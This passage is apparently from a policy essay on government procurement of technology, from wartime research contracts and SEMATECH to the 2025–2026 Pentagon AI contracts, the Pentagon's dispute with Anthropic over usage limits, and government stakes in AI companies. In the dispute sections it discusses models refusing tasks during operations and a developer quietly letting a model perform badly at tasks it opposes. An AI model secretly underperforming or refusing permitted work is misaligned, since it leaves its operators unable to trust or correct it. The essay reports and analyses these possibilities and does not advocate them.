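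Truman's committee mostly left strategy alone and examined contracts already under way, so companies did not have to wait for its approval before starting work. Its record is good evidence that outside scrutiny can coexist with speed. But when its investigators came across spending on the atomic bomb, the Secretary of War asked Truman to stay away, and he did.

In 1942 Congress passed the Renegotiation Act, which let officials reopen a contract after the work was done and recover profits they judged excessive. The armed forces could therefore sign quickly at a rough price and correct it once the real costs were known. But a company that expected to hand back its savings had less reason to cut costs, so harsh renegotiation could make a fixed-price contract work much like a cost-plus one. Officials tried to avoid this by letting efficient producers keep more profit.

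Gross and Sampat also measured the long-run effects of the research contracts. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, and compared them by the share of their 1940s patents that OSRD had funded. Before 1940, patenting followed the same trend in clusters that later received a lot of OSRD money and in those that received little. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. Neither the wartime contractors' own patents nor later government research money explains the difference. Gross and Sampat think companies and inventors gathered where the wartime work had been done and built on one another's results.

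Some of that growth could have come at the expense of other places, because researchers moved, but probably not all of it did. After the war, American patenting in the most heavily funded fields rose over 50% more than patenting in the same fields in Britain and France. Kilgore's worry about concentration also seems justified, since the gaps between regions widened.

Timing matters more than the size of the effect in a race measured in months. Patenting in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, fell back to its pre-war level after 1945 and took off only in the 1950s. The contracts delivered weapons within a few years, but the wider industrial advantage took a decade or more. Gross and Sampat doubt that the result carries over directly to today's larger and more global research system. They give a similar warning in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, although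 they think parts of OSRD's approach are still useful in a crisis.

### Chips, from Apollo to SEMATECH

The integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon, shows that a buyer can advance a technology without funding its invention. Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the first ones in 1958 and 1959, largely with their own money. The Air Force had funded research at Westinghouse on a different approach, molecular electronics, which integrated circuits soon overtook.

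The government then became almost the only customer for integrated circuits. NASA needed light, reliable electronics for Apollo's guidance computer, and the Air Force needed them for the Minuteman II missile. According to John Tilton's 1971 study *International Diffusion of Technology*, the government bought every integrated circuit sold in the United States in 1962 and still bought 37% in 1968. Over that period, the average price fell from $50 to $2.33 as manufacturers learned from producing in volume. Early military and space orders paid for much of that learning, and civilian buyers benefited from the lower prices. Few commercial customers would have paid $50, though nobody can say how quickly prices would have fallen without those orders.

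By the 1980s, the worry was that Japanese chipmakers were taking market share from American ones. In 1987, fourteen American companies formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing. The Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it. The aim was to increase research that benefits the whole industry, which each company would rather leave to the others.

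The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tested this in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) by comparing SEMATECH members with other American chip companies before and after the consortium began. They found that members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, or roughly 9%, and they attribute the cut to members no longer duplicating one another's work. The consortium may therefore have produced as much knowledge for less money, but it did not produce the extra research spending that was meant to justify the subsidy. If members were saving that much, they had good reason to fund the consortium themselves, and they kept it going after federal funding ended in 1996.

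The comparison is imperfect because SEMATECH's members were mostly large companies that had chosen to join. American chipmakers regained the lead in world sales in the early 1990s, but a trade agreement with Japan, a stronger yen and Intel's success with microprocessors all helped, so it is unclear how much SEMATECH contributed.

### Fewer prime contractors

After the Cold War, the Pentagon began using its power as a buyer to consolidate the defence industry instead of expanding it. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defence, told the heads of the main contractors over dinner that the budget could no longer support them all. The department then let merging companies charge some of their restructuring costs to government contracts. According to the Pentagon's 2022 report *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base*, the resulting consolidation reduced the number of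 aerospace and defence prime contractors (the companies that hold the main contract and hire the others) from 51 to five. The number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to three, and the number of fixed-wing aircraft suppliers from eight to three.

Howell and colleagues measured innovation over the same period by counting patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary of their work in Microeconomic Insights, reports that in 1976 the big contractors produced about 15% more innovation than similar companies outside defence. By 2019 they produced 15% less, or 40% less excluding citations by the contractors themselves. The contractors' profits rose substantially over these years.

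The mergers may not have caused the decline. Computing and software moved quickly in civilian markets during those decades, so defence companies could have fallen behind even if all 51 had survived. Patent data also leave out secret work. The mergers more clearly weakened the government's bargaining power. A fixed price protects the taxpayer only if another bidder might undercut it, and with two or three suppliers left, the government often has to accept the price it is offered or go without.

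### Whether public research money adds to private money

Public funding can crowd out private research if companies use the money for work they would have paid for themselves. It can also crowd in private research by leading companies to spend more of their own money. The effect is hard to measure because governments choose which industries to fund. If they back industries that are already growing, the funding looks more effective than it is.

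In *The intellectual spoils of war?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023) studied how public research funding affects private research, using data on industries across rich countries and on individual French companies. They isolated the effect by using changes in an industry's predicted defence research funding, because defence budgets rise and fall mostly for military and political reasons. On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or company. The additional private research also raised productivity.

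SEMATECH seems to contradict this, but its members could save money by pooling their research. By contrast, a defence contract that may lead to large orders gives a company a reason to spend more.

Moretti and colleagues also found that public funding in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. This benefits the world as a whole, but it means that some of the money a government spends to extend its lead helps its rivals. The study does not show that those rivals gain as much as the country that pays.

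The percentages do not transfer easily to AI. Suppose the government spends $1 billion on an industry's research and companies spend $4 billion. By the study's percentages, an extra $100 million of public money would bring in $200 million to $240 million of private money. If companies were already spending $100 billion, the same $100 million would bring in $5 billion to $6 billion, which is hard to believe. The study is better evidence about industries where the government pays for a large part of the research.

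How the government asks for research also matters. Howell and colleagues studied an Air Force programme for small companies that traditionally invited proposals on very specific topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought it might need. Three evaluators scored each proposal and the budget set the cutoff, so winners just above the cutoff were much like losers just below it. The main sample included 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won such an award before.

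| Outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Later Pentagon contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | about 17% |
| Later venture capital investment | +12 points | about 7% |
| Later patent | +8.9 points | about 11% |
| Later patent of high originality | +7 points | about 4% |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, even though it was worth about $150,000 at the first stage, compared with $50,000 for an open one. Winning a conventional award did make a company more likely to win further awards from the same programme, which is the kind of dependence the Air Force was trying to avoid. Open competitions attracted younger companies and more companies from places such as Silicon Valley, but that does not explain the whole difference, because open awards still had better results among 507 companies that had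 applied to both kinds of competition.

The study is unusually convincing on cause and effect, though Rathje works for the Air Force and the lead author, Sabrina Howell, served as an unpaid government employee for the research. It counts any later Pentagon contract as a success, even if the contract did not use the technology in the original proposal. The best-known winner is Anduril, a military technology start-up whose first government contract was an open award in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts, and it later beat Boeing and Lockheed Martin to a place in a drone aircraft programme.

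Congress has since required every part of the Pentagon that runs such a programme to hold open competitions, and in 2026 it renewed the programme through fiscal year 2031 (Clouse, 2026, *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*). Howell and colleagues think the awards work partly because a start-up can use one to show investors that a large customer is interested. Unlike a leading AI developer, a small competitor might need that help.

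### The 2025 contracts with AI developers

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The office said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question (CDAO, 2025). *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes them as two-year contracts.

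The Pentagon can spend up to each contract's ceiling but has not promised to. When it first announced OpenAI's award in June 2025, it committed only about $2 million at the start, under a fixed-amount prototype agreement of the "other transaction" type. If all four contracts reached their ceilings, the total would be only $800 million, which pays for adapting models that private investors have already funded. The Pentagon therefore avoids most of the risk of developing the models but gains little say in how they are built.

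The Pentagon gets early experience with the best models and help from their developers. The companies get revenue, insight into what the armed forces need and a good position for later orders. The Pentagon also avoided depending on one supplier by choosing four. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* reports that by the autumn of 2026 Google and OpenAI had extended their agreements to classified networks, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection had signed similar ones. The same request to Anthropic led to a legal dispute over permitted uses.

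The announcement gave the ceiling and the general purpose, but not the terms. Many of the terms became public only after The Intercept, a news site, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

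OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract. But The Intercept had asked only for completed agreements, the document was not marked as a draft, and a Pentagon lawyer confirmed it, then withdrew the confirmation. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* adds that OpenAI has not published the full contract and that large parts of the updated agreement are blacked out.

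The meaning of the phrase is also uncertain. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks it probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards. It could also mean something more innocent, since a model that refuses every question about weapons is of little use to a military analyst, and the document does not specify which requests the model should stop refusing. According to Punto Informatico, the public version of OpenAI's contract bars mass surveillance of Americans and control of autonomous weapons. Outsiders cannot check whether a blacked-out clause qualifies those limits.

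### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is closer to the old model of government research. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories in one platform, where researchers can train AI models and use AI agents to plan experiments. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

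Here the government offers companies decades of experimental data and laboratories where they can test a model's predictions, neither of which they can easily buy. In return it gets access to their models, chips and engineers. The executive order left the department to write the rules on who owns inventions and who may license them, the same questions that divided Kilgore and Bush. In June 2026 Trump added a military purpose, telling the department to use the mission to develop AI for national security, partly through partnerships with companies.

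### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, sets out how the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies should buy and use AI. It gave them 120 days to revise their procurement so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors and close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their own staff.

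The memorandum offers companies help as well as orders. Agencies are to partner with "willing" developers to protect their technology, including against the distillation that Chinese companies have used to catch up. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, attack models in joint exercises to find weaknesses, and carry out security research that companies could not do alone. If this help stops a rival from stealing a model's weights, it could preserve more of the lead than faster procurement would.

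In return, the government wants control over the systems it depends on. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system in use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The case for this is strong, since a commander should not lose a system in the middle of an operation because a supplier objects to it. But developers update their models often, sometimes to fix a safety fault. If each important fix needs approval, the rule itself causes delays, and a fault may stay in service longer.

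Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. Agencies can end a contract for default, which treats the company as having broken it, or for convenience, which requires no fault and normally entitles the company to payment for the work it has done. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a legal analysis, reads the provision as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That inference is reasonable, but the memorandum does not state it directly, and which companies lose contracts will depend largely on what officials count as a pattern.

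A company can still refuse these terms, but it could now lose its work with every national security agency if it does, including work through other contractors.

The memorandum is public, but Trump also ordered a classified annex, and the clauses that carry out his policy will be in contracts that the public may never see. The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, but it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The privacy group EPIC dismisses its references to constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

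An agency head can keep working with an excluded company under a waiver of up to a year, but must report the waiver within 30 days to two of the president's assistants. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Congress may choose to oversee the security partnerships. Truman's committee was able to do this kind of oversight in wartime because it could call contractors and officials as witnesses and publish their testimony.

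## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

When the Pentagon awarded Anthropic its contract in July 2025, defence agencies were already using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses a target and attacks it without a human decision. Eight months later, after the company had refused to give up those limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its contracts on security grounds. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully.

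### From a contract clause to a ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Its terms were looser than the public version's and allowed, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two bans and could not see what the military asked the model to do, so in practice the limits depended on the customer's promise. Pentagon officials worked under these limits for about two years, and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

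In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. From December Dario Amodei exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

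On 9 January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy required the "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. Around the same time, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that the company might interfere. Lin found no evidence of what the executive was worried about, or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Amodei told the department that he did not object to the use.

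On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

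After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received its notice on 4 March, the same day that Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to agreeing a new contract. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into defence contracts.

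### Two laws with different wording

Hegseth used two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One is section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed out of concern about attacks on military systems through foreign-made parts. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

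| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Advance notice to the supplier | None in the statute, but Congress must receive an explanation | Required, unless an urgent security interest calls for immediate action |
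| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, so a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found procedural faults in that Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth had never withdrawn his order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, though the government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed him to give it. Lin's ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

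The appeals court reasoned that Anthropic changes how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that to change how a product works is to "manipulate" it in the ordinary sense of the word. FASCSA, unlike section 3252, does not require a hostile motive. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the two judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law and no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

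Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She relied on the familiar rule that a catch-all phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she read it as covering only subversive or deceptive acts. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

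Both readings have drawbacks. Under Henderson's, an agency could not use FASCSA to remove a product from its contractors' systems if the supplier had openly restricted its use, even though a refusal in combat does the same damage whatever the supplier's motive. The majority's reading is hard to confine to cases like this one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that it could cover an online software provider that can cut off nonpaying customers, or any developer that can send out updates. An agency would still have to show that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work. But the majority let Hegseth make what it called a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, so the second requirement may not restrain agencies much.

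### The same events, seen as punishment or as a contract dispute

The courts also disagreed about motive, a question unaffected by the different wording of the two laws. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its opinions, but does not require it to buy from a company that rejects its terms. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions. The Pentagon had tolerated the two bans for years, and its records contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

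The appeals court found that the conflict was a contract dispute. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and the department had kept negotiating after Amodei published essays calling for limits. The majority attributed the change in February to the company's refusal of a term the department considered essential.

The two rulings conflict less on this point than they first appear to, because Lin was judging more than the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Trump's order covered agencies with no security role, and Hegseth's covered private business unrelated to the military. Both orders are hard to explain as precautions against a faulty model. The appeals court considered only the supply chain decision, for which a contractual motive is more plausible.

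Lin and the majority also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before the company could respond, and thought Anthropic could easily have corrected a basic misunderstanding about its technology. The majority thought the government needed to act quickly and that a chance to respond afterwards was enough. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic says the majority also treated the missing steps as harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That is an odd reason to excuse the omission, even if it may well be true of Hegseth, because a hearing is meant to change the mind of an official who has got something wrong.

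### Why the military wants no supplier's veto

Unlike a rifle maker, an AI developer can influence how the army uses its product after the sale, because the developer's preferences are part of the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of principles and values, and nobody can list in advance every request such a model will refuse, since testers can only try the situations they think of. If the model refused a request during an operation, people could die before anyone found a substitute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the department raised this danger and that the majority found the concern reasonable.

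The government also argues on democratic grounds that a clause permitting all lawful uses leaves in place every limit Congress has enacted, and that Congress can add more. It argues that voters choose the president who commands the armed forces but do not control the head of a software company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier taking on critical military work while keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

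Someone has to interpret even a narrow ban. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed boundary, and an officer may have to decide within minutes whether a search crosses it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. From the company's side this was a concession, since it allowed exceptions to the ban, but an officer in the middle of an operation would have to ask a private company for permission.

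Finally, the department says it cannot solve the problem just by not buying Claude, because its contractors build Claude into their own products. Lin answered that Michael never raised this point in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules also apply to subcontractors.

These arguments are stronger than the evidence the Pentagon offered about Anthropic. Michael first warned that the company could shut down or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it. The government dropped the claim and then argued that a future version might contain hidden limits. But the department tests each new version before deciding whether to install it, and any AI supplier could hide something in a model. The main example of a refusal came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial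 model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The majority answered that Anthropic, unlike other suppliers, had shown itself "willing and able" to enforce its terms through training. That is a real difference, but it leaves the choice of remedy hard to explain. Signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not remove the danger of hidden training, yet Michael was still seeking that signature the day after the designation. If the danger was instead the missing clause, the department could have ended the contract.

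Lin saw this, and Hegseth's threat to compel supply from a company he was also calling a risk, as signs that the security reasons were a pretext. A more generous reading is that the Pentagon found Claude both valuable and unreliable, and that the more it depended on Claude, the more a refusal would hurt. That would explain why officials kept bargaining and allowed six months to remove Claude, but not why they announced the result before assessing the risk.

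### What a penalty for refusing could cost

Anthropic says it never asked to run military operations. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only the right to decline to supply a product for work that he thinks it cannot do safely. Kelly Dunbar, the company's lawyer, told the appeals judges that the government can simply not buy a model that does not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Agencies normally reserve the supply-chain label for companies from countries that the United States regards as adversaries, and Dunbar argued that the label did lasting damage to Anthropic's reputation.

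Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic in October, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. They predicted that developers would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, and that the armed forces would lose good technology during a contest with China. MeriTalk reports that their example was Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, in which the Pentagon remained interested.

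The second prediction has partly come true. The Pentagon has been removing a model that Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities", but other parts of the government kept working with the company. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA started using Mythos in April, while Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March was blocking the wider ban. The United States probably loses little of its lead over China as long as rival American models are nearly as good, since the Pentagon can switch to one of them. It would lose more if several leading developers refused the same terms.

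So far, the evidence that the designation deters safeguards consists mostly of fears. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the ban, and trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts ended and partnerships frozen. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. The appeals judges doubted the harm because the company's reported value had risen to more than $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin gave such figures little weight because the company's growth came after she had suspended the ban. In any case, a small company that depends on military contracts could not take the risk that Anthropic took.

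The appeals ruling may also discourage openness. Anthropic put its limits in the contract, where the customer could read and reject them, and the majority held that good motives made no difference under FASCSA. A developer with similar doubts could now decide it is safer to avoid military work, or to say nothing and let its model perform badly at tasks the developer opposes. The second choice would leave commanders with the hidden unreliability that the Pentagon fears.

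### Where the case stands

Because the two laws are separate, the Pentagon needed to win under only one of them. It can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for the department, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using it. Contractors have received requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and they cannot always tell which uses count. For example, an accounting program that runs on Claude might or might not be part of performing a defence contract. Steptoe found that, as of October, the department had not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the ban broadly.

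On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, for Law360). That claim is hard to reconcile with the majority's reading of "manipulate", which applies to far more than AI. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

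### Who should set the limits

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, that none had raised such concerns, and that none would ever hold a veto. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Yet the public version of OpenAI's contract contains bans similar to Anthropic's. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that the Pentagon had accepted from OpenAI the principles it called unacceptable from Anthropic. Amodei, however, dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

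The answer depends on how the clauses define what they forbid. A clause that forbids only unlawful surveillance adds nothing to the law and is compatible with "all lawful uses", whereas one that forbids mass surveillance even when it is lawful gives the supplier the limit Anthropic wanted. Either can appear in a press release as a ban on mass surveillance, and because parts of OpenAI's agreement are blacked out, it is unclear which kind it contains. The Anthropic lawsuit revealed more because the government publicly filed its whole record, including the two sides' negotiating emails.

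A developer knows its model's weaknesses best, so its warning that a model can't reliably choose targets deserves attention. The Pentagon can test that claim, and may find that a later model is reliable enough. But testing can't settle how far the government may surveil its own citizens, and a developer's engineers have no special authority on that question. A contract is also a weak way to set that limit. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach, and a ban in one contract does not bind the next supplier.

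Courts can enforce existing limits, but neither court in this dispute decided whether the military may use AI for the two purposes Anthropic refused. Both sides' arguments support action by Congress. If a private company should not decide what the armed forces may do, and existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, then Congress is the body that can set a rule for every supplier and every administration. A related Senate bill covers incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, but it does not address which uses the law should forbid.

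## Government shares in AI companies and national AI projects

As a customer, the Pentagon could bargain with Anthropic, stop buying from it or punish it. A part-owner can also change a company's policy if its shares carry enough votes. Since 2025 the US government has bought stakes in dozens of companies. Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have both suggested that the government should also own part of the leading AI developers.

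Public ownership takes four main forms, listed here from the least control to the most.

| Form | What the government controls | Who runs the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive minority stake | Nothing beyond its existing legal powers | The company | The US stake in Intel |
| Voting stake with board seats | Some or all major decisions, depending on its share of the votes | The company, under a board that includes public directors | Sanders's bill on AI companies |
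| Publicly led project | Goals, money, secrecy and the results | Contractors | The Manhattan Project |
| Full nationalisation | Everything | The state | British coal mining after 1947 |

A government share in a company does not always provide both income and control. Through a "golden share" in US Steel, agreed in 2025, the US government can veto some of the company's decisions but has no claim on its profits. Its stake in Intel gives it a claim on profits but almost no say in how the company is run.

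### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, a total of $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company. The government used money it had already awarded Intel, without taking shares in return, but had not yet paid. About $5.7 billion was grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon. In exchange for the shares, the government gave up its right to reclaim another $2.2 billion it had already paid Intel, or to share in profits from it.

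According to Intel, the government has no board seat or special right to information, and must vote with the board on most matters. The government also holds a warrant to buy another 5% of the shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, the part that makes chips for other companies. The warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories, because the sale would let the government buy shares far below their market price at other shareholders' expense.

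A passive stake still has some influence. S&P Global noted that the deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder. A block of nearly 10% that usually supports the board makes it harder for other investors to replace the management. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* quotes Intel's warning that the stake reduces other shareholders' voting rights. Intel was also not entirely free to refuse the deal. Days earlier, Trump had called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China.

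The government has made a large paper profit on its Intel shares. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that they were worth as much as $61 billion at their peak and roughly $41 billion in late October 2026. That is more than four times what the government paid. But the higher share price doesn't show that public ownership improved Intel's chipmaking, and the deal gave the company no more public money than it was already due.

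By then the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants, costing around $30 billion. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, says that Congress approved the 2008 bank rescues but did not vote on this programme. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told reporters that the portfolio has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Outsiders therefore have no single official to question about its results.

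### The 2026 proposals

Early in 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. In June senior officials held preliminary talks with AI companies, including with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about companies voluntarily giving shares to the government, according to a report cited by Reuters. By July the figure under discussion was 5% of OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Under Altman's wider plan, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia would also give 5% each.

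An offer like this may also serve OpenAI's interests. A small stake would cost the company less than a heavy tax, and a government that holds shares has a reason to want the company to do well. If competitors had to give up the same percentage, the offer wouldn't put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

Trump welcomed the idea. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters in June, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). When *TIME* later asked whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might". CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that, as of July, Anthropic had held no such talks. Neither company had announced a deal by early December 2026, when Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia instead. On 23 November, he had said that he would have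 "loved" one but was worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

Sanders published a much more ambitious bill on 18 June, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of investments, like the one Norway built from its oil revenue. The bill would make each AI business with more than $200 million in annual sales issue new shares to the fund until the fund owned half the company. The bill covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as large models. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI business first.

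A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. It would appoint directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when these goals conflicted with the company's profits.

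Fortune (2026) described Sanders's earlier outline as giving the public voting rights and board representation. The bill tells the commission to fill as many board seats as its votes allow, so half the shares could give it more than half the seats. Under the usual rules, the candidate with the most votes wins each seat, so the fund could fill the whole board if enough private shareholders didn't vote. If they all voted for the same opposing candidates, the result would be a tie.

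Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it once Democrats take control, but some senators on his side oppose public stakes or doubt their value.

### What 5% and 50% would be worth

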